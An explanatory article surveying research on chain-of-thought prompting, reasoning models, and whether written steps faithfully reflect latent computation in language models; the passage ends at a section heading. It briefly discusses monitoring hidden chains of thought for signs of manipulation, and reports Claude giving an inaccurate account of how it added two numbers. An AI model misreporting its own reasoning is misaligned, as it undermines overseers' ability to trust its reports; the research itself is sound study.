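# Chain-of-thought prompting and whether extended reasoning reveals latent reasoning in language models

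## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what might it reveal?

Chain-of-thought prompting prompts a language model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Researchers at Google named the method in January 2022, when they found that it more than tripled their largest model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems without further training. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained their leading models to write such steps without being asked, often at great length.

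It is much clearer that chain-of-thought prompting works than why it works. The common claim that the steps reveal reasoning already in the network could mean several different things. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) described the science of whether these systems reason at all as "far from settled".

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a network with a fixed number of layers. Each token of the text so far enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Every layer rewrites these lists, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and after the last layer the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A program then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it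 to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred forward passes.

The stack has the same number of layers for every question. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that the model therefore cannot adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of the problem before it produces an output. Results also move only upward through the layers, so a useful result from near the top can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes. Some newer designs may work differently. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth".

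*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named the method, illustrates the difference with a small problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? In one run, the prompt also contained a similar problem about tennis balls, followed by only its answer. The model likewise gave only an answer, 27, which is hard to explain because no addition or subtraction of 23, 20 and 6 produces it. In the other run, the prompt included the working for the tennis-ball problem. The model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave 9 as the answer.

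In the run that ended in 27, the pass that produced the number had only the question and the example as input, so the subtraction and the addition both had to happen within one pass through the model's layers. In the run that ended in 9, the pass that wrote the 3 only had to subtract. A later pass could then use that 3 just like the numbers in the question, and only had to add 6. The longer reply also took several dozen forward passes, compared with a handful for the short one.

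### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Hobbyists noticed the effect before researchers measured it. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a dated list of work on the subject, includes forum posts from 2020 in which users got OpenAI's GPT-3 to work through arithmetic in conversations with fictional characters. Researchers had been training networks on written-out solutions to algebra problems since 2017.

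Nye and colleagues, at Google and MIT, reasoned that when a task is too long for one pass, a model could write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" and read them back. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, they gave it the school method as text: 9 and 7 make 6, carry 1; then 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to add. Models that had to give the sum at once failed even at the largest size tested, and failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits. Scratchpads also raised accuracy on evaluating polynomials, from 8.8% to 20.1% for a model with four examples in its prompt and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller, specially trained model.

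Writing out intermediate steps in a scratchpad did not always improve accuracy. When Nye and colleagues had only 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that traced Python programs line by line got the result right on 5% of the test tasks, against 10% for a model that predicted it directly. The tracing model did better once they added some 17,000 programs to the training data. They also took a model that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained it further to give sums directly, but the earlier training brought no significant benefit. For addition, at least, the gain seems to have come from writing out the steps when answering, with very little coming from having trained on them.

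Wei and colleagues wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and placed them in the prompt before the question, without any further training of the network. Their main test was GSM8K, a collection of math word problems that take several steps to solve. The comparison below gives the percentage of problems solved and each model's size in parameters, the learned numbers that make up a network.

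| Model | Parameters | Immediate answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The 56.9% score slightly beat the previous record of 55%, which had taken a specially trained GPT-3 and a second model to check its answers. Only the larger models improved. The small ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, though chain-of-thought prompting had already tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They also cautioned that larger models tend to differ in other ways, such as the amount of training, so size alone may not be the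 cause. The gain also depended heavily on the task, and problems that need a single step showed little or no improvement.

Perhaps the model learns how to solve the problems from the worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed the question and its response back with a second phrase asking for the final answer. With a version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. Worked examples still did better, at 48.7% and 93.0%, but adding the same sentence to every question achieved most of the gain. Small models also benefited little from this method.

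Accuracy on MultiArith depended on the wording. The single word "First," scored 77.3%, almost as high as the full sentence, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase at all. The successful phrases all start the model on a worked solution. Kojima and colleagues concluded that large models hold a great deal of untapped knowledge "hidden inside" them. They are surely right that the skill came from training, since five words cannot teach arithmetic. But the full sentence both cues the model to treat the question as one that needs working out and makes it write many more tokens, each with its own forward pass, so the scores cannot separate the two effects.

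Nye and colleagues had ended their paper by suggesting that a model could be rewarded for correct answers and left to learn for itself how to use the scratchpad. That is reinforcement learning, and in September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained along those lines. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong high-school mathematicians, with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on its chain of thought. Other developers released similar models, and DeepSeek's R1 was among the first, in January 2025. Models of this kind are now called reasoning models.

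The jump from 12% to 74% is a different kind of result from the 2022 scores, because GPT-4o also writes out its working on such problems. Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, whereas a prompt changes only the input to a finished network. A better score after training might therefore come from longer chains, better chains, or skills the model did not have before.

### Three claims in one word

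Wei and colleagues made three suggestions about chain-of-thought prompting, each of which could be what people mean when they say it "reveals" reasoning. They argued that standard prompting gives only "a lower bound" on what a model can do, so better prompts may bring out more (the ability claim). They noted that a model that writes out steps can spend additional computation on the problems that need it (the computation claim). They also described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window" into the model's behavior (the report claim), but added that fully accounting for the computations behind an answer was still an open question.

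The ability claim is about latent ability, a skill that a model shows with some prompt, way of sampling its answers or light training, but not when asked directly. The report claim involves latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation that the model does in its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) without writing it out. It also involves faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought correctly reports what produced the answer.

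Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as the apple example shows. Suppose that the network could already reach 9 in a single pass, but the bare-answer format made it more likely to guess wrong. A differently worded prompt would then also get 9 without any steps. Suppose too that the network's layers compute the net change, 14 fewer apples, and subtract that from 23. In that case, the request for steps has drawn out a latent ability, but the answer did not need the computation that the steps supplied, and the network did not take the written route through 3.

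A hypothetical network fails on the apple problem under every prompt. Its developers then train it on a hundred thousand similar problems to write a row of dots before each answer. Afterwards it gets 9, but only when the dots are there. The training created this skill rather than revealing a latent one, and the dots don't describe the network's reasoning. But the network needed the computation from the extra forward passes to reach the answer, so only the computation claim holds in this case.

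A chain of thought can accurately report a model's latent reasoning without improving its score. For example, a model might solve 23 − 20 + 6 by subtracting and then adding within its layers, and immediately answer 9. When asked for its working, it writes 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. These steps match its latent reasoning, but writing them doesn't help because the model had no unused ability to draw out and already had enough computation.

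Real cases are probably mixtures. A natural guess about the 2022 apple example is that a later pass used the written 3. If so, the text is a fair record because it was part of the computation. The record would still be incomplete, since each pass that wrote a token also did computation that the text doesn't show.

The ability claim is easy to satisfy if a request for steps counts as "some prompt", because every gain from such a request then shows a latent ability to solve the problem by writing out steps. Whether the network could also have solved it without writing them out is a separate question that is harder to settle.

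Wei and colleagues made a first attempt to separate the explanations using the largest LaMDA model, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it answered immediately and 14.3% when it wrote out steps first. When the examples in the prompt had a row of dots in place of the steps, it solved 6.4%. When the steps came after the answer, where they might still call up useful knowledge but were too late to help with the calculation, it solved 6.1%. So in that model, neither extra tokens nor a cue to reason was enough on its own. This is decent evidence that the content of the steps mattered, though nobody had trained the model to use the dots. It is very little evidence about whether the steps report how the model reached its answer, because steps can be useful without being a true account of that process.

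A chain of thought can be faithful without being correct. Asked how many six-inch pieces can be cut from a four-foot wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM wrote that 4 × 6 = 24 and answered 24, when the right answer is 8. Those steps are wrong, but they may be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. A model can also give a correct answer that does not follow from its written steps. In one problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the rest must be counted. LaMDA worked out 12 for each group, then correctly answered 12 without subtracting the two groups from 36.

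Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in correct answers and found all but one or two logically sound. They found this only partly reassuring, because a model seldom guesses the answer to an open arithmetic problem correctly, but it can much more easily reach the right answer through bad steps on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

The report claim has since become the one that matters in practice. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains from users and showed them a summary, partly so that it could one day monitor the raw chains for signs that a model was manipulating someone. Its announcement said that the hidden chain would let the company "read the mind" of the model, assuming the chain "is faithful and legible".

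## On which tasks do written steps help?

Many of the early gains came from arithmetic word problems. By 2024, people generally expected written steps to help with nearly any problem that takes reasoning. To test this in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched all 4,642 papers from three research conferences held that year. They found 110 papers that compared asking for steps with asking for an immediate answer, with 1,218 such comparisons in all.

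Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph. The average gain was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without them. Sprague and colleagues did not consider this last difference an advantage for written steps, because writing them takes more computation, and a fair comparison would allow another method the same amount.

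They also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and saw the same split. The gain from written steps reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems, but was close to zero on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. One common-sense question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Answering it takes some thought, but unlike 12 × 4, it can't be worked out with an agreed formal system.

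The best-known result in "To CoT or not to CoT?" comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The paper sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Those with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from written steps. The sign is a crude marker of mathematics, but it does catch calculations in subjects like physics.

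Written steps sometimes helped outside mathematics and formal logic, where 59 of 182 pairings of a model with a question set showed a statistically significant gain. Of those 59 gains, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor. Ten of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA, whose questions are designed to break down into parts. There was no overall gain on MuSiQue, though its questions also require linking several facts.

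### Models that already write steps

Sprague and colleagues published their analysis in the same month that OpenAI announced o1, so it describes models that wrote steps because they were prompted to. Such prompting has since become less useful. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each of eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times with each prompt. They told the models to "Think step by step" in one prompt and to give only the answer in another.

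Asking for steps raised the average accuracy of the five models without built-in reasoning by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, a gain that could be due to chance) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). It also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 points. Among the three reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, and responses took 20–80% longer.

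OpenAI's o-series models write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so the report measured only the effect of asking. The small gains it found for reasoning models therefore do not mean that the steps matter little to them.

Many newer models have a setting that turns their thinking on or off, which allows a better comparison. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) gives results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 2024 AIME. *ActuBench* (2026) covers multiple-choice questions for actuaries, and *CT0* (2026) 171 subtasks from 40 cybersecurity challenges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

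| Model | Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 24 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Actuarial questions | 85 | 98 |
| alias3-max | Cybersecurity subtasks | 56.1 | 56.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Cybersecurity subtasks | 54.4 | 54.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was unusual among the six models in the actuarial comparison. On average, turning thinking on raised scores by about 3.5 points at roughly two and a half times the cost, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 2 points worse with it on. The cybersecurity result is based on one attempt at each subtask. Thinking may also have helped in a way that result doesn't show, since alias3-max completed 17 full challenges with thinking on and 13 with it off, though that difference could easily be luck.

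A bigger problem is that models seldom answer immediately with "thinking off". Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. A second model judged the outputs of three Qwen3 models and classified 92–100% of those written with thinking off as containing reasoning. The 39-point gap on the AIME is therefore between a long chain of thought and a shorter one, so it probably understates how much written steps help on that exam. The cybersecurity models could also write up to 32,000 tokens with thinking off, so they may have reasoned in their visible replies.

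Even so, written steps help mostly on the same kinds of tasks as in 2024. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a benchmark of 72 domains on which extra reasoning generally helps with arithmetic, geometry, algorithms, formal logic and strategic games. It brings little or no benefit in the many domains that consist of simple factual questions.

Written steps may now help with questions that combine several facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), turning thinking on raised accuracy for most models, especially on FRAMES, a test that requires linking facts. GPT-5 mini also made up facts much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash made up facts more often, partly because with thinking off it had declined to answer over 58% of the questions.

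### When steps lower accuracy

Extended thinking can also make a model perform worse. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it helped with questions about what a speaker intends but hurt on trick questions and simple physics, where the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes less accurately with thinking on.

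Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for a way to predict when written steps hurt a model's performance. Psychologists have long known that putting thoughts into words can hurt people's performance. People who describe a face, for example, are then worse at recognizing it. Liu and colleagues picked three such tasks where the cause seemed likely to apply to language models too.

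The first task used made-up words that follow hidden rules. The model saw 15 examples and had to decide whether a new word followed the same rules. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it wrote out steps. Accuracy fell for seven of the eight models tested both ways. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is weaker evidence because it compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, and other differences between the two models may account for part of the gap.

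In the second task, models had to pick out a photo of the same person from five similar faces. All six models did worse when they wrote out steps, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51.2%.

The third task was to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, but every vehicle also had a unique color, so a model could memorize the answers. To learn the labels, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered immediately and 12.5 when it wrote out steps. With steps, it got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, probably because its reasoning kept returning to the 80% rule, even though its prompt contained every correct answer.

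Liu and colleagues also tried three tasks where thinking hurts people for reasons that should not apply to models. For example, choosing between apartments with dozens of features is hard for people because they forget some of the features, whereas a model can reread the list. Written steps mostly helped or made no clear difference on the three tasks. On one set of questions about whether two statements contradict each other, GPT-4o's score rose from 53.2% to 93.9%.

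Long reasoning can lower accuracy on questions where brief reasoning would not. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statistics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. Its long chains included attempts to use every number in the prompt. Some questions imitated famous puzzles, including one that mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models' reasoning compared this question to the birthday paradox and began the complicated solution, although the answer was 1.

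Longer reasoning also made Claude Opus 4 less accurate at predicting students' grades from their habits. The model gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

The most dramatic drop in the paper was in the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1, which fell from 70% to 30% on the fruit questions with five distractions. Those figures compare the shortest and longest of five responses sampled for each question. A response might be long because the model had already gone wrong, so length may result from errors as much as cause them. The results for Claude Opus 4 are more convincing, since its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also links long reasoning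 to failure on questions about what other people believe, where capping thinking tokens helped.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and they found no such decline on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

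In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple made a much stronger claim about the limits of reasoning models. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The model had to list every move, and a single illegal one counted as failure.

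"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying it. On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of their 64,000-token limit left, so a lack of space did not seem to explain the failures. Lack of a method did not seem to explain them either, because the models failed at about the same point when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

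The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out the same month. It credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and made three main objections.

Some of the puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues tested had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with *k* seats and *N* pairs has a solution only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat with three seats can therefore carry no more than five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested six and above and scored every attempt as a failure. They left those cases out of their revised paper, and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

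Lawsen also argued that the models hit their output token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, while one for 13 takes 82,000 and exceeds the limit. The revised paper drops everything above 12 disks. But most models collapsed before nine disks, where the full list of moves would take only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models choose to stop early, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain the typical failure with eight disks well, because the first error came at around move 40 of 255.

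Finally, Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution instead of the solution itself. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reported very high accuracy but ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so the models may be recalling them. The programs still show that the models know the method, so their trouble with the puzzle lies in carrying it out step by step over hundreds of moves.

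A constant error rate per move can partly explain a sudden collapse in accuracy. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves also became less reliable as the puzzle grew. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which implies an error rate well below 1% per move, but on larger puzzles its first error came at around move 40, which implies a rate of 2% or more.

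Later models still show the pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped sharply on harder ones, often by more than half. They took an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expected a model that truly followed a procedure to get worse gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies the chances of getting each move right, gives an abrupt drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

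The point at which a model collapses is therefore more useful to know than whether it collapses. If the error rate fell from one move in 100 to one in 1,000, success with eight disks would rise from 8% to 77%, and the collapse would come about three disks later. Utsho and colleagues published in April 2026, so they did not test later models. Their results support a narrow version of the Apple paper's claim, that models of that generation lose accuracy on long, exact sequences, but give only weak support to the strong version, that the thinking is an illusion.

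### Why the gains might cluster in mathematics

Sprague and colleagues tested which part of solving a mathematical or logical problem the steps help with. They had models first turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then either answered straight from the plan or worked through it in steps, and in a third version ordinary software ran the plan. On many of the tests, having a plan accounted for only a minority of the gain from writing steps. Models usually had to work through the plan to do well, and the software did better in most cases. So steps seem to help mainly with carrying out a calculation and keeping track of the results.

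This fits the computation claim, that written steps supply processing that an immediate answer lacks. But the ability claim predicts much the same pattern. People write out their working far more often for algebra than for common-sense questions, so a model's training text probably contains many more good examples of algebra to imitate. Shojaee and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suspected that examples of River Crossing were rarer on the web.

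When written steps don't improve performance on a task, the result is just as ambiguous. The model may already do the necessary computation in a single forward pass, or it may lack a fact that it can't work out by reasoning.

The tasks on which written steps lower accuracy are more informative. GPT-4o scored 23 points lower on the made-up words when it wrote steps, which would be odd if steps were only extra computation. What it wrote, or the approach that came with writing, must have led it to worse answers. When it answered immediately, it got 87.5% right, so it had learned a good deal about the hidden rules from 15 examples. The written steps evidently failed to capture whatever it used to reach those answers.

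## What can a model work out without writing steps?

GPT-4o sorted made-up words by hidden rules without writing any steps, but a network could do that by comparing the new word with all 15 examples at once. Latent reasoning takes more than one step, and researchers have mostly looked for it with two-hop questions, where you need one fact to find another. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", you have to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother was Lula. Stevie Wonder is the middle entity, whose name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

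If a model can name the singer of "Superstition" and can name Stevie Wonder's mother, but can't name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it has both facts and has failed to combine them. Models that answer immediately often fail this way, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and they do better when they write out steps. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorized it.

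### Traces of the middle entity

One way to tell the difference is to test whether the network recalls Stevie Wonder when it reads "the singer of 'Superstition'". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They took the list of numbers that a layer held at the end of the phrase and turned it into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name measured how strongly the network had recalled him. They then changed the song to "Thriller", which he did not sing, and compared the two scores.

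If the song had no effect on the network, "Superstition" would produce the higher score about half the time. In the smallest LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, it did so for up to 71% of prompts, depending on the layer. Changing "singer" to "plagiarist" instead gave a peak of 63%. Larger versions recalled the middle entity more often.

Recalling Stevie Wonder only helps if later layers use that information to identify his mother. To test this, Yang and colleagues altered the network's activations to strengthen the recall, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 60% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. Both effects occurred together for about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

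Both effects varied widely across the 52 types of question. For up to 23% of the types, both occurred in more than 80% of prompts. Model size clearly helped with recall but made little difference to whether the model used the middle entity.

These percentages measure how often the numbers moved in the right direction, not how often the model answered correctly. A prompt counted even if the model reached its answer some other way. So LLaMA-2 has a two-step route, but the experiment doesn't show how often that route determines the answer. Yang and colleagues thought they might be underestimating two-step reasoning, because they expected the process to be spread over more layers and tokens than they examined.

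### Running out of layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each fact appears. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the middle entity and Yoko Ono as the answer. They copied the model's internal numbers for the word "Imagine" into a separate run, whose prompt led the model to describe a series of things such as Syria and Samsung. If the model then described John Lennon, the numbers must have encoded him. The technique is related to activation patching, in which researchers copy internal states from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

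For questions the models answered correctly, this method found the middle entity in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. It found the answer at the last word of the question in 71–86% of cases. The table shows the average layer at which the entity and the answer first appeared.

| Model | Layers in the network | Middle entity appears | Answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
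| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On average, every model identified the middle entity before the final answer, as two-step reasoning requires. But this order can also cause failures. If the fact about John Lennon's marriage is stored in early layers and the model identifies him only after passing them, it can't go back to look up his wife.

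Biran and colleagues tested this idea on questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each half correctly when asked separately. They copied the numbers from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the run continue, so the result passed through the layers in between a second time. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

That figure is on the high side, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer network has nearly 500 pairs. There is also fairly little direct evidence that the model identifies the middle entity too late. The entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in only four of the six models, and never by more than three layers on average. Still, the network had computed everything in the copied numbers itself, so in at least some of the failures, the model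 probably had both facts but ran out of layers to combine them. Writing "John Lennon" as a step solves the same problem by putting his name in the text.

### Ruling out memorized answers

Many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with her name without identifying John Lennon. Biran and colleagues therefore gave each model two incomplete versions of every question. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with Yoko Ono is guessing a famous name, and one that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" the same way is relying on an association between her and the song. The researchers dropped every question that a model got right in either form, which removed 10–14% of the original 82,020.

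This filter does not detect whether a model has already read the answer to the full question. According to Balesni and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* found that memorized answers could explain most, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions. They added that a model's training text is too vast to filter reliably, so the role of memorization remains uncertain.

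To rule out memorized answers, Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of facts about fictional characters, each consisting of a marriage and a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. They then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 pairs. The answers to these questions had never appeared anywhere.

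The models had learned the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out steps, but they did no better than chance when they answered immediately.

The order in which layers store facts can't fully explain this failure, at least for facts that a model has only just learned. If the network stored the birthplaces in lower layers than the marriages, it could identify the spouse too late to look up the birthplace. But if it stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, and the model still could not combine them. Adding a training signal that pushed the network to represent the spouse internally while it read the question didn't help either.

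Yet models did combine two invented facts without writing steps when both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After training on the statement that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often answer "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?" Nothing in its training data linked this Kevin to Python's creator, so it must have used Python as an intermediate step. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary models can do two-step latent reasoning.

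It is less clear why a model succeeds with a real fact but fails with an invented one. Balesni and colleagues mention that a network may store some facts more than once. A model's training data includes a huge number of texts about Python, so perhaps the model can retrieve those facts from several layers, which 30 wordings of an invented birthplace would not make possible.

Success on tests with real facts may make a model look better at joining separate facts than it is, because those facts often appear in the same document. Tests with two invented facts can make it look worse than it is, because developers don't normally teach models facts that way.

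Small models can fail even when the prompt contains all the information they need. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts gave the birth years of three people, followed by three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to supply Bob's birth year. Most of the models did not reliably beat the 33% accuracy of guessing among the three years. The best, 8-billion-parameter models of the standard design, were right about 50% of the time, but they lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

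Balesni and colleagues probably got better results than Allen-Zhu with facts in the prompt because their models had much more training. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models were trained on a trillion tokens, about a fifteenth as many as the similarly sized Llama 3.1, and had no further training. Allen-Zhu expects that a model large enough to learn two-hop questions would still fail at three hops, and recommends adding reasoning examples to the training text from early on.

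### Tracing individual answers

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached individual answers, something that averages over thousands of questions don't show. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the network out of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. This let them chart which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

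When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence of two-step reasoning than finding the Texas features alone, because it shows that the answer depended on them. The researchers also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorized association alongside the two-step route.

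A model can also do latent work on text that it will not write until much later. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began a line of rhyming poetry, features for possible rhyming words were active, and these influenced how it wrote the whole line.

In the study's best-known example, Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the total, while the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

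Anthropic's research summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, points out that models learn their own strategies during training. Claude's explanation of how it adds probably came instead from the many texts in which people explain addition, so it describes a plausible method that the network did not use.

But Claude gave that explanation after its answer, so it was not a chain of thought. The example shows that a model can be wrong about how it reached an immediate answer. It doesn't show whether the steps a model writes before answering are any more reliable.

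The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successful traces are good evidence of what the network can do, but they may not be typical.

### How large a problem fits in an immediate answer?

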